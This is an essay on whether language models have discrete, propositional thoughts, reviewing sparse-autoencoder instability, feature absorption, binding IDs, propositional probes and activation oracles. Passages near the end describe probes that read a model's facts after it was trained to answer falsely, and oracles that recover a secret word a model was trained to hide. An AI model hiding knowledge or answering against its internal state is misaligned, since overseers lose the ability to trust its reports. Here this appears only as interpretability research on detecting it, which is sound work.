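Goldstein and Levinstein do distinguish occurrent from dispositional beliefs when they discuss an argument by Grace Helton. Helton holds that a state is a belief only if the believer can change it in response to strong contrary evidence. A model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so the information stored there may not qualify. But new information in a prompt changes the activations, so a model could have occurrent beliefs without dispositional ones. That would reverse the usual dispositional account, in which a passing judgment expresses a belief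 the person already has.

They expect philosophers who require internal representations to find it easier than interpretationists to decide whether models have beliefs. Evidence from behaviour is much more limited for models than for people, but researchers can inspect everything that happens inside a model.

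## Whether the recovered features are the network's own units

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary turns each activation vector into a short list of contents. To pass the test of determinate division, that list must depend on the network and not on how someone trained the autoencoder. If two dictionaries reconstruct the same vectors equally well from different contents, at least one list isn't the network's own, and perhaps neither is.

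In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of features canonical if it is unique (it has no variants), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its features breaks down into simpler ones). Determinate division requires less, because there could be a fact about which contents a network has even if some of them had parts, just as there is a fact about which compounds are in a bottle even though compounds are made of elements.

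Some researchers have hoped to list every feature in a model and then check whether the model is safe. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out that this hope seems to presuppose a single objective decomposition, a point they credit to the interpretability researcher Lewis Smith. Smith distinguishes a weak hypothesis about features from a strong one. The weak hypothesis is that networks represent many of the things they compute with as directions. The strong one is that they represent practically everything this way, and that each direction has one meaning people can understand on its own. Only the strong hypothesis implies that a large enough dictionary would describe a network completely.

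Examples like the Golden Gate Bridge feature support the weak hypothesis, and Smith thinks the evidence for it is now good. Even in large numbers, such examples do little to support the strong hypothesis. A network might use a quantity that matches nothing in its input or output, as a program uses a counter to record how many times a step has run. It might also move knights correctly in chess without any state that represents the rule, which would make the rule tacit in O'Brien and Opie's sense. Occurrent thoughts could be discrete even if the strong hypothesis is false, as long as thoughts are among the things that have their own directions.

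### One vector and two dictionaries

Suppose a network uses three units to represent objects. Blue adds (1, 0, 0), square adds (0, 1, 0) and large adds (0, 0, 1), so a large blue square produces (1, 1, 1). Two people each train an autoencoder on this network. Both dictionaries contain the three original directions plus one more. In the first dictionary the extra direction is (0.71, 0.71, 0), which stands for "blue square". In the second it is (0, 0.71, 0.71), which stands for "large square".

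| Dictionary | Sum that gives (1, 1, 1) | Active features | Total strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either, without its extra direction | 1 × blue + 1 × square + 1 × large | 3 | 3 |
| First | 1.41 × blue square + 1 × large | 2 | 2.41 |
| Second | 1 × blue + 1.41 × large square | 2 | 2.41 |

All three sums are exact. An autoencoder's training penalises either the number of active features or their total strength, so it favours the two shorter sums, but the vector gives no basis for choosing between them. If blue squares are more common than large squares, the first dictionary will have a lower penalty on average. But this advantage depends on how often things occur together, which the network may not use.

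The next layer could show which sum describes the network best. If it has separate units that respond to blue, to square and to large, the longest sum is best, and both autoencoders have sacrificed accuracy about the network for a shorter list. Leask and colleagues describe a similar case with three colours and three shapes. Six directions are enough to describe any coloured shape, but a larger dictionary may learn nine, one for each combination, because each object then needs only one active feature instead of two.

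### Different seeds, different features

An autoencoder's training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, using the same data in the same order and changing only the seed. Each had about 33,000 features. They matched the features one to one to make the paired directions as similar as possible overall. They counted a pair as shared if the dot product of the two features' directions was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. The two autoencoders shared 42 per cent of their features. Autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent.

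Training more autoencoders helped only a little. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unshared features were easy to describe, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a clear description does not guarantee that another autoencoder would find the same feature. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

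In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a less discouraging result from a much larger experiment. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2's residual stream. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. Roughly half the features were stable (reappearing in at least 95 per cent of runs) and about 10 per cent were unstable (at most 5 per cent). These figures aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because the models differ and Gerasimov's team compared only decoder directions. Dictionary size probably matters too, since Paulo and Belrose found less agreement between larger dictionaries.

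The unstable features were also active less than half as often as stable ones, and removing them did much less damage to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate. The automatic descriptions of unstable features often mentioned fragments of words, while those of stable features more often mentioned phrases and broader meanings. So the features that look most like the contents of thoughts are also more likely to reappear when the seed changes.

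With longer training, from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell and then levelled off at about 8 per cent.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable features are different descriptions of the same thing. The unstable directions from one run occupied a smaller subspace of the activation space than the stable ones did, and other runs found nearly the same subspace. A line or a plane through zero is a simple example of a subspace. Two runs can find the same plane and still describe it with different axes.

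They tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had directions spread through the whole space, and autoencoders with different seeds found nearly all of these. The other twenty lay in a single plane, and those reappeared across seeds only about a quarter of the time, although each had a definite direction. So different seeds can give different features even when there is a right answer. But a plane contributes only two numbers to the vector, and a later layer that takes weighted sums of those numbers could not distinguish twenty contents when several are active. It might make more sense to describe such a layer as having two variable contents than twenty fixed ones.

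### Splitting, combining and absorption

Larger dictionaries often divide a feature into more specific ones. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a feature for base64 text became three in a larger dictionary, one each for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. This needn't count against a determinate division into features, because the general and specific features may belong to different levels of one classification, as "dog" and "greyhound" do. A person looking at a greyhound can think of it as both.

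Leask and colleagues compared eight dictionaries for GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features, by moving features from one dictionary to another and measuring whether the rebuilt vectors improved. Some features of the larger dictionaries each closely resembled several features of a smaller one, which suggested that they were combinations, as "blue square" combines "blue" and "square".

To check, they trained a second autoencoder on the directions in one of the dictionaries instead of on the model's activations. It represented a feature for Albert Einstein as a sum of directions for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with E. On average it used about four directions per feature, and its sums accounted for 55 per cent of the variation in the original directions. The Einstein feature may have parts, but these experiments don't show that it is only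 their sum, because much of the variation was left unexplained.

A feature can also be missing from the list of active features when its content is present. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied a feature of Gemma 2 2B that responds to words beginning with S. It failed to respond to the word "short", although the model can spell that word and a readout trained on labelled examples detected the S. Instead, a feature for the word "short" itself was active, and its direction included a component of the S direction. That component was about a fifth as large as in the main S feature, but the "short" feature was about five times as strong, so it contributed roughly the same amount. When Chanin and colleagues removed the S component from the "short" feature, that feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's answer about the first letter.

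The sparsity penalty explains what Chanin and colleagues call feature absorption. The word "short" always begins with S, so an autoencoder with one feature for "short" and another for words beginning with S would need both active to describe it. If the autoencoder builds the S into the "short" feature and switches the general S feature off for that word, it needs only one active feature and still rebuilds the vector perfectly. Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the training loss when one feature occurs only alongside another, and found it in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds trained by other people.

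Absorption is a reason to distrust the dictionary, but not to doubt that the network has definite content. The trained readout found one direction that worked for "short" as well as for other words, and that direction describes what the model represents better than a feature for words that begin with S except "short". Agreement between seeds doesn't prove that a dictionary is correct either, because the penalty pushes every run towards absorption, and different runs could converge on the same wrong list.

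### What a dictionary leaves out

No dictionary rebuilds activations perfectly. The ones that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2 left between 10 and 17 per cent of the variation unexplained. Leask and colleagues found that enlarging the dictionary from 768 to 98,304 features reduced the average squared error by 58 per cent, but the last doubling reduced it by only about 6 per cent.

A larger dictionary would capture at least some of what is left over. Of the 1,536 features in Leask and colleagues' second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". Both dictionaries had higher error on texts where that feature was active, but the smaller one's error rose twice as much. Some of the rest could be information that a sum of fixed directions describes badly.

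Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the features are right either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial vectors of 100 units from 3,200 known directions, with about twenty active at a time. When all the directions were equally common, a TopK autoencoder, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each vector, recovered 99.9 per cent of them. Three other designs explained about two thirds of the variation but recovered almost none of the directions, and one of them found only three. When some directions were much more common than others, as features are in real text, every design explained about 71 per cent of the variation. The TopK autoencoder then recovered 43 per cent of the directions and the others recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common.

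This experiment had a correct list of features, and most of the autoencoders failed to find it despite earning respectable scores. Korznikov and colleagues also ran the comparison that Shi and colleagues cite, between normal autoencoders and ones with nearly random directions. On real language models, the nearly random ones scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the normal ones, and were about as good for making targeted edits to the model. Such scores are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own directions.

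Bricken and colleagues found some interpretable features even in a model with shuffled weights. Heap and colleagues got a similar result for language models with random weights, and Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the test with a random version of GPT-2. The random model's features could still score highly on automatic interpretation, but most of them did not reappear under a different seed. The large stable group in the trained model is therefore evidence of structure that GPT-2 acquired in training, even if the dictionary doesn't divide that structure correctly.

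### Days on a circle

All these results concern features that are single directions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for contents that need more than one direction. They grouped similar directions from autoencoders for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and plotted the results. In both models, the days of the week formed a circle in the right order, and so did the months.

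Any pair of directions spans a plane, so Engels and colleagues needed a way to tell a real two-dimensional feature from two separate one-dimensional features. They call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift of the axes, it separates into parts that vary independently or parts that are never active together, and irreducible otherwise. Latitude and longitude could be an example of parts that vary independently, and breeds of dog an example of parts that are never active together.

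If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius one, with Monday at (1, 0), then Tuesday is at about (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). A first coordinate of 0.62 rules out every day but these two, so the coordinates aren't independent, and rotating the axes doesn't make them so. They also can't be two features that are never active together, because most days need both coordinates. The days therefore count as irreducible. Real activations are less regular, so Engels and colleagues measure reducibility by degrees. The days and months were among the least reducible groups they found in GPT-2.

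Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to answer questions that involve adding days or months, according to Engels and colleagues' intervention experiments. A circle suits this task because moving one day ahead is the same rotation from any starting day.

The idea of superposition doesn't predict such an arrangement. It explains overlap between directions as a result of crowding, so it shouldn't matter which features overlap as long as the total interference stays low. In practice, though, related features tend to lie near one another. Someone who had accurate labels for the seven day features but didn't know their positions could not work out how the model adds days, because the model uses those positions.

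It isn't clear how common these shapes are. One of the paper's authors later wrote that, among roughly 2,000 groups of directions from Mistral 7B, only those for days and months looked clearly interesting. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, instead chose concepts that vary smoothly and examined how Llama 3.1 8B represents them. They found curved arrangements for age, temperature and colour as well as for days. Moving an activation along some of these curves changed the model's answers gradually. Their method can only find shapes for the concepts they thought to try, but their results suggest that the earlier search missed some.

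### Subspaces as the units

If a content occupies a curve or a plane, an ordinary autoencoder can describe it in many ways. With days, for example, it can give each day its own direction, or it can combine a few directions that serve as axes. Bhalla and colleagues found that autoencoders tend to mix the two, with some features that respond to a small stretch of the curve and others that overlap with them. They think this explains some of the disagreement between autoencoders trained with different seeds, since different sets of directions can cover the same curve equally well.

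Features with more than one dimension also account for some of the splitting. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that if an autoencoder may use fewer directions at once than a feature has dimensions, it needs more and more directions as the permitted error shrinks. If a feature's values lie on a circle, for example, and the autoencoder has seven evenly spaced directions but can use only one at a time, the error can be as large as 43 per cent of the radius. With a hundred directions it is at most about 3 per cent. Two perpendicular directions used together, with negative values allowed, would rebuild every point exactly, so the hundred recovered features would not correspond to a hundred separate units in the network.

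Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, therefore replaced single directions with small blocks of directions. Their block-sparse featurizers choose a few blocks for each vector and can use every direction within a chosen block. On artificial data made from known lines and curved shapes, a block typically captured 93 to 97 per cent of the variation in the shape it matched, compared with about 53 per cent for the features of a TopK autoencoder. In an image model, the featurizers mostly recovered contents with two to four dimensions.

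Within a block, the choice of axes is arbitrary. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), which applies the method to robot-control models, notes that rotating a block's axes, with a matching change to the encoder, changes neither the subspace nor the rebuilt vector. Fel and colleagues conclude that the basic unit is the subspace, not any particular set of directions in it. This fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that subspaces can be stable when directions aren't, and it would mean that activations still divide determinately, but into subspaces instead of directions.

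So far, block-sparse featurizers have only partly solved this problem. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, trained ten of them with different seeds on 128 artificial features, half straight and half curved. The blocks agreed well across seeds overall, but some curved features ended up in one block in some runs and in two in others, even when there were exactly as many blocks as features. A new rule that stops overlapping blocks from being active together raised the share of well-recovered curved features from 77 to 90 per cent.

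The researcher also has to choose the size of the blocks. Jerpelea and Ananthram gave every block three dimensions, and a single block sometimes absorbed three unrelated straight features. They tried mixing blocks of different sizes, but none of their training methods sorted the features into blocks of the right size. The boundaries between blocks are therefore partly arbitrary, as the directions were.

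### Convergence, usefulness and rival divisions

Better methods might still converge on one list of features. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) support this possibility with a mathematical argument in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*. They consider two networks that represent the same features but mix them differently across their units. If few enough features are active at once and their directions don't overlap too much, a method that finds the exact sparsest solution will recover the same features from both networks, apart from their order and sign. They also trained pairs of toy networks from different random weights, and found that networks with 16 or 32 units looked much more alike after autoencoders had separated their 64 features.

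The proof shows that superposition alone doesn't make the division indeterminate, but it assumes that the activations are sums of a fixed set of features, which is one of the points in dispute. Peng and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes for embedding models shared their most common features, which suggests that the assumption is at least roughly true of some trained networks.

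Another defence of sparse autoencoders is that they are useful. Wu and colleagues had reported that simple baselines beat them on AxBench, a test of how well a method makes a model bring a chosen concept into its answers. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that this was largely because the features were badly labelled. They chose and labelled features of Gemma 2 by comparing when each one was active with the tags people had put on Stack Exchange posts. Strengthening these features worked almost as well as LoRA, a way of retraining a model by adding a small number of weights, though asking the model to mention the concept still worked better.

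This is good evidence for the weak hypothesis, since the selected features had effects that matched their labels, but it is no evidence for the strong one. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the fifty best matches between features and labels, so their results don't cover the many thousands of others. A different dictionary might also have contained directions that worked equally well.

One can also deny that there must be a single correct list of features. Geographers divide a continent by river basin for some purposes and by climate for others, and neither map is wrong. Leask and colleagues view dictionaries similarly and advise researchers to choose a size that suits their task. Dennett and Davidson would not object to treating a network's thoughts the same way.

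Whether this is enough for discrete thoughts depends on how the divisions are related. Different divisions of the same thing can both be real, as river basins and climate zones are, because water and weather behave differently across their borders. Similarly, if "blue", "square" and "blue square" each affect a different later unit, the network has all three contents. But if two dictionaries disagree about whether a vector contains "blue square" or "large square", and nothing in the network responds to either combination, the dictionaries' usefulness doesn't make either content one of the network's thoughts.

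### Discrete contents with continuous values

A circle of days could be a discrete content in the same way that a car's speedometer and fuel gauge are separate instruments, although each can show any value in a range. If some change removed the whole plane containing the circle and left the network's other contents alone, the day would pass the test of separate presence, even though Monday and Tuesday are neighbours on a curve. A log of the network's thoughts would then have one entry for the day, with a value that varies, instead of seven entries that switch on and off.

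Thoughts about things that vary continuously already work like this. Someone can think that the soup is about as hot as yesterday's, or picture a particular shade of green that has no name. Such a thought doesn't merge with the thinker's other thoughts just because the temperature or shade could have been slightly different. Discreteness requires a clear boundary between one content and another, and a content can have that boundary even if it could take any value in a continuous range.

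It is harder to say where one feature ends and another begins, because Engels and colleagues' definition depends on which inputs one considers. In texts about places all over the world, latitude and longitude might vary independently and count as two features. In texts about Iceland, where most towns are near the coast, knowing a town's latitude would narrow down its longitude. The same two directions could then count as one irreducible feature, even though the network's weights would be the same. Using the network's training texts would remove the analyst's choice, but how separate two features are would still be a matter of degree, because real features are rarely either fully independent or completely inseparable.

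The border is fairly clear for the days of the week, because their circle stands out from the other groups and the model calculates with it as a whole. When related features shade into one another, there may be no fact about whether they are one content or several. So some of a network's contents could be determinately separate and others not, depending on how its later layers use them.

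## Whether features add up to propositions

Even if every feature in an activation vector had a clear boundary, we might not be able to tell what the network is thinking from a complete list of the active ones. Suppose the features for John, Mary and loving are all active. The thought could be that John loves Mary or that Mary loves John. The network may also take this to be true, have it as a goal, or have only read a sentence that mentions it. To pass the test of propositional grain, something in the activations has to distinguish John loving Mary from Mary loving John. Establishing whether the network believes it is a separate and harder problem.

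### One list, several propositions

Fodor and Pylyshyn raised this problem in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They compared neural networks with classical systems, which work on symbols arranged like the words of a sentence. The symbol "Mary" is part of "John loves Mary", and its place there makes her the one who is loved. A classical system can also respond to the arrangement alone, for example by writing "P" whenever "P and Q" appears, whatever P and Q are. A set of active features has no such arrangement.

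One reply is to build the roles into the features. Instead of "John" and "Mary", the network could have "John as agent" and "Mary as patient", where the patient is the person the action affects. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" then activate different features. Fodor and Pylyshyn showed that this fails when the network represents two relationships at once. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" activates loving, hating, two agents and two patients. "John hates Mary and Bill loves Sally" activates the same features, and so does "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary".

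The network could have a more specific feature, such as "John as the one who loves Mary". But it would then need about as many basic features as there are sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has roughly as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe.

The binding problem is the general problem of representing what goes with what, and the superposition catastrophe is the confusion that arises when several combinations are active together. Suppose Clouseau thinks that the butler is lying and the cook is honest. If his brain simply adds the features for butler, cook, lying and honest, the total is the same as if he thought the cook was lying and the butler was honest. This ambiguity differs from the interference that overlapping directions cause, because it would remain even if all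 four directions were at right angles. A linear readout could then recover each feature perfectly, but not which person he thinks is lying.

### Multiplying fillers by roles

Smolensky (1990) answered Fodor and Pylyshyn in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*. His method treats a structure as a set of roles and the things that fill them. In "John loves Mary", John fills the role of lover and Mary the role of beloved. Each filler has a vector and so does each role. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies every entry of the filler's vector by every entry of the role's vector. The resulting list of products is the tensor product of the two vectors, written $f \otimes r$. The network then adds the bindings together:

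$$s = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i$$

Vectors with two entries can illustrate this. Let John be (1, 2), Mary (3, 1), the lover role (0.6, 0.8) and the beloved role (0.8, −0.6). John as lover is then (1 × 0.6, 1 × 0.8, 2 × 0.6, 2 × 0.8), or (0.6, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6).

| | John loves Mary | Mary loves John |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of John and Mary | (4, 3) | (4, 3) |
| Lover binding | (0.6, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6) | (1.8, 2.4, 0.6, 0.8) |
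| Beloved binding | (2.4, −1.8, 0.8, −0.6) | (0.8, −0.6, 1.6, −1.2) |
| Sum of the two bindings | (3, −1, 2, 1) | (2.6, 1.8, 2.2, −0.4) |

The sums of the bindings differ between the two sentences, but the plain sums are identical. Adding the two role vectors to the plain sums would leave them identical, because both sentences have a lover and a beloved.

To find the lover in (3, −1, 2, 1), the network projects the vector onto the lover role, (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of the role with the first two numbers is 1.8 − 0.8 = 1, and with the last two it is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. The result is (1, 2), which is John. The same calculation on (2.6, 1.8, 2.2, −0.4) gives (3, 1), which is Mary. All four units take part in both bindings, so the bindings are superposed in van Gelder's sense, but the readout is exact.

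The readout is exact here because the two role vectors are at right angles. If they had the same length but were 60 degrees apart, reading out the lover would give John plus half of Mary. Smolensky proved that a different set of reading vectors removes this error as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Garg and colleagues' example of reading "cat" without "happy" relies on the same fact.

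Tensor products don't automatically prevent the superposition catastrophe. Suppose John loves Mary and Bill loves Sally. Projecting onto the lover role gives John plus Bill, and projecting onto the beloved role gives Mary plus Sally. The results would be the same if John loved Sally and Bill loved Mary. Smolensky describes this confusion for pairs of letters, where the roles are "first" and "second" and *ab* and *cd* together have the same vector as *ad* and *cb* together.

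His remedy is to use roles that depend on the neighbouring item, such as "followed by *b*". John would then fill the role "lover of Mary", and Bill would fill "lover of Sally". These roles resemble the features that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought absurdly numerous, but the network doesn't need a separate basic feature for each one. It can make the vector for "lover of Mary" by multiplying the vectors for "lover" and "Mary". However, the number of units needed grows quickly. With 100 entries in each vector, binding two items takes 10,000 units and binding three takes a million.

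Fodor and Pylyshyn had accepted that a network could represent structure by imitating a classical computer, but they knew of no other way for it to do so. Smolensky's method is a clear counterexample, at least to the claim that a pattern of activation can't represent who loves whom. They could still object that the vector for John is not literally part of the final pattern in the way that the symbol "John" is part of a sentence, which raises the problem of whether the vector can cause anything. And Smolensky designed these representations by hand, so they are not evidence about what networks learn.

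### Matching tags in language models

Transformers have an advantage over a single set of features because they have a separate vector for every token. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) studies short passages in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. The model doesn't add Alice, France, Bob and Thailand into a single vector, but it still has to track which country goes with which person. Because the pairing is new to the model, this information must be in the activations rather than the weights.

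Feng and Steinhardt found that models mark which items belong together by attaching matching labels, called binding IDs. When a text pairs Alice with France and Bob with Thailand, the vector at "Alice" is roughly the sum of a vector for Alice and a vector for the first ID. The vector at "France" is likewise roughly a vector for France plus one for the first ID, although the ID has a different vector on countries than on names. Bob and Thailand carry the second ID. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose ID matches his.

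They tested this by exchanging the tags inside LLaMA 30B. Averaging over many passages cancelled out the particular names and countries and left the difference between the first tag and the second. They added this difference to one person's vector and subtracted it from the other's. The model's accuracy fell from at least 99 per cent to at most 1 per cent, because it now gave each person the other's country. Exchanging the countries' tags had nearly the same effect. Exchanging both pairs of tags brought accuracy back to at least 97 per cent, as the account predicts. Random vectors of the same length hardly affected the answers.

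In another test, they altered the signals that encode each token's position so that the two names seemed to have swapped places. The answers barely changed, so the model must have been relying on something in the vectors at the names rather than on where the names were in the text.

The tags also seem to be fairly general. In passages with three people, the researchers replaced the tags with ones from the same task or from other tasks. Accuracy was 88 per cent with tags from the same task and 71 per cent with tags from a task about coloured shapes, compared with 31 per cent for random directions and 33 per cent for guessing. Every sufficiently large model they tried in the Pythia and LLaMA families used such tags, and swapping tags worked better in larger models. But they also found a question-answering task in which a model bound items differently.

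Binding by addition works only because the vectors stay separate. If the model added up the vectors for Alice, France, Bob and Thailand, tags included, the total would be the same as if Alice lived in Thailand and Bob in France. So none of the four vectors carries the proposition that Alice lives in France, which depends on a match between the tags in two of them. Even if a sparse autoencoder correctly listed the contents of every vector, someone would still have to compare the tags to find the proposition.

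Matching tags are only part of the mechanism. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) covers nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and ten binding tasks. It reports that models look up an item partly by its place in the order of the items in the passage. This works well near the beginning and end of a passage but becomes unreliable in the middle. There the models also depend on a lexical mechanism, which finds an item through its partner (Ann through the pie she loves, for example), and a reflexive mechanism, which points directly to the item.

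These results don't necessarily conflict with the test in which the names changed places, since a tag could encode that Alice came first and still encode it after her name is moved. But they suggest that binding can be a matter of degree. Feng and Steinhardt found that a model confuses two tags when their vectors are close together. In the middle of a long list, there may be no definite fact about which of two pairings the activations represent, even if they represent every name and country clearly.

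A model also may not assemble every proposition it could work out. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tests models on descriptions of boxes whose contents change as the text goes on. Readouts of Llama 3.1 70B did not recover the current contents of all the boxes from the residual stream at the final token. The information could be spread over earlier tokens or be in a form these readouts miss. The model may also work out what is in a box only when needed, in which case it could answer a question about any box without having had a thought about every box.

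### Propositions from activations

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) used binding tags to read whole statements from a model's activations. A probe is a simple readout trained on examples with known answers. Each passage gave the country, occupation and favourite food of two people, making six propositions, such as that Carol lives in Italy. The model, Tulu 2 13B, has 40 layers and 5,120 dimensions.

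One set of probes detects the names, countries, occupations and foods. Each possible value has its own direction. A probe picks the value whose direction has the highest dot product with the vector at a token, or no value if every dot product is below a threshold. The method then compares tags and assigns each country, occupation and food to the person whose tag matches best.

Feng and colleagues looked for the part of the activation space that carries the tags. They took passages about two people and moved their tags to a midpoint, so that the model could match people with attributes only by chance. They then calculated which small changes to a person's vector and an attribute's vector, made together, would restore the right answers. Fifty dimensions captured most of the effect. Swapping two people's values in those dimensions swapped the countries the model assigned to them, even in passages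 about three people, although the calculation had used only passages about two.

They trained the probes on simple template sentences and tested them on new templates, on short stories with the same facts, and on Spanish translations of the stories. For comparison, they asked the model about each fact. The table gives the share of passages with all six propositions right and, in brackets, the average overlap with the correct list. Overlap is the number of propositions that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in either.

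| Passages | Model's answers | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 100% (1.00) | 97% (0.99) |
| Stories | 93% (0.98) | 55% (0.90) |
| Spanish stories | 40% (0.78) | 26% (0.78) |
| Templates, with an instruction to answer the opposite | 7% (0.49) | 98% (0.99) |
| Stories, with the same instruction | 4% (0.48) | 55% (0.90) |
| Spanish stories, with the same instruction | 6% (0.51) | 24% (0.76) |
| Spanish stories, after training to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0% (0.00) | 9% (0.68) |

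Telling the model to answer the opposite ruined its answers but hardly affected the probes. In the last row, after the model had learned to give wrong answers in Spanish, the probes still found most of the propositions but got a whole passage right only 9 per cent of the time.

Feng and colleagues also replaced the fifty tag dimensions with fifty random ones. On the templates, the other probes still identified the names, countries, foods and occupations almost perfectly, but the overlap for whole propositions fell from 0.99 to 0.33. Getting three of the six pairings right gives an overlap of 0.33, because the two lists then share three of their nine distinct propositions. Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection applies exactly to this version of the probes, which identified the right concepts but had no way to put them together.

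In a further test, the text gave the gender and occupation of two people, sometimes against the stereotype. The model's answers often followed the stereotype instead of the text. The probes were much less biased but still showed some bias. Stereotypes therefore seem to affect both how the model binds a gender to an occupation and how it uses that binding.

This is good evidence that activations can have propositional grain, but the propositions are very simple. The probes assign the relation by the type of attribute, so a name matched with a country always yields "lives in". They cannot produce "Carol has never lived in Italy" or "Carol hates Italy". They also don't cover the case of John and Mary, where both items are names and the order matters. Feng and colleagues mention binding fillers to roles as future work. In passages with three people, their measure also did not reliably distinguish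 the second person's tag from the third's.

### Sentences from activations

Other methods have a language model describe an activation in words, which avoids a fixed list of possible statements. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) explains that some put the activation into a prompt in place of a word and ask a model about it directly, while others train a model for the task.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained copies of language models, called oracles, to answer questions about activations. The oracle's prompt contains placeholders. At each one, an activation vector from the model being studied is added to the output of the oracle's second layer. The training set had about a million examples. In some, the oracle answered questions about the instructions the studied model had received. In others, it classified a text or predicted the words before or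 after it.

They then tested the oracles on models trained to give hints about a secret word without ever using it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. The word wasn't in the text that produced the activations, so the oracle can't simply have been repeating its input. But a secret word is a single concept, so recovering it doesn't require binding.

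An oracle's answer can be wrong, and its failure to mention a content isn't good evidence that the content is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines blind spots in fine-tuned oracles and distinguishes what an activation represents from what an oracle can put into words. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) compared five ways to estimate how far to trust an oracle's answer on the secret-word task. When the oracle had to write a free-form answer, the best guide was how often it gave the same answer in twenty attempts.

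Fraser-Taliente and colleagues check the descriptions from their natural language autoencoders differently, by having a second model rebuild each activation from its description. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that the descriptions can't be checked directly because nobody knows what thoughts an activation encodes. The rebuilt vectors accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the originals.

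The descriptions tend to get the theme right but the details wrong. For example, a description of a text about a historical dynasty might mention a king who isn't in the text. One would expect such errors if general concepts were easier to recover than how they fit together, although language models also make up details for other reasons.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that the descriptions are somewhat connected to what the model does next. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", as the description of its activations indicated. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and turned both versions back into vectors. Adding the difference between these vectors to the model's activations changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

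That experiment replaced one set of concepts with another, so a list of concepts might have worked as well as full sentences. A stricter test would use two descriptions that differ only in who did what to whom, such as "the butler accused the cook" and "the cook accused the butler". If the vectors rebuilt from them were nearly the same, a good reconstruction would not be evidence that the description had the right structure. If the vectors differed, and the real activation was reliably closer to the one rebuilt from the correct description, the method would have found more than a list of concepts.

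### From content to attitude

A probe could correctly find the proposition that Carol lives in Italy without showing whether the model believes it, supposes it for the sake of argument, or is just keeping track of a story. Chalmers illustrates this difference between contents and attitudes with a thermostat, which represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and aims at its being 70. Both contents are temperatures, but 70 degrees is a goal because the thermostat turns on the heating to reach it, while 60 degrees is closer to a belief because it depends on how warm the room is. Chalmers uses a broad notion of attitude that includes such simple cases, and he doesn't claim that thermostats have minds.

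He points out that probes have a built-in bias towards belief. Researchers train probes on examples labelled by whether a proposition is true, which works for finding states that track the truth. It is much less clear how to label examples of a goal. Features in a sparse autoencoder might represent some attitudes, such as uncertainty, but the model would still have to bind the uncertainty to a particular proposition.

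One way to test whether a content works like a belief is to change it and see what the system does. Chalmers describes an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues on a network trained to play the board game Othello. They trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's activations, then altered the activations to change a represented piece from black to white. The network's next moves suited the altered board. This is better evidence of a belief-like state than a successful readout alone, because the network acted as though the piece were white.

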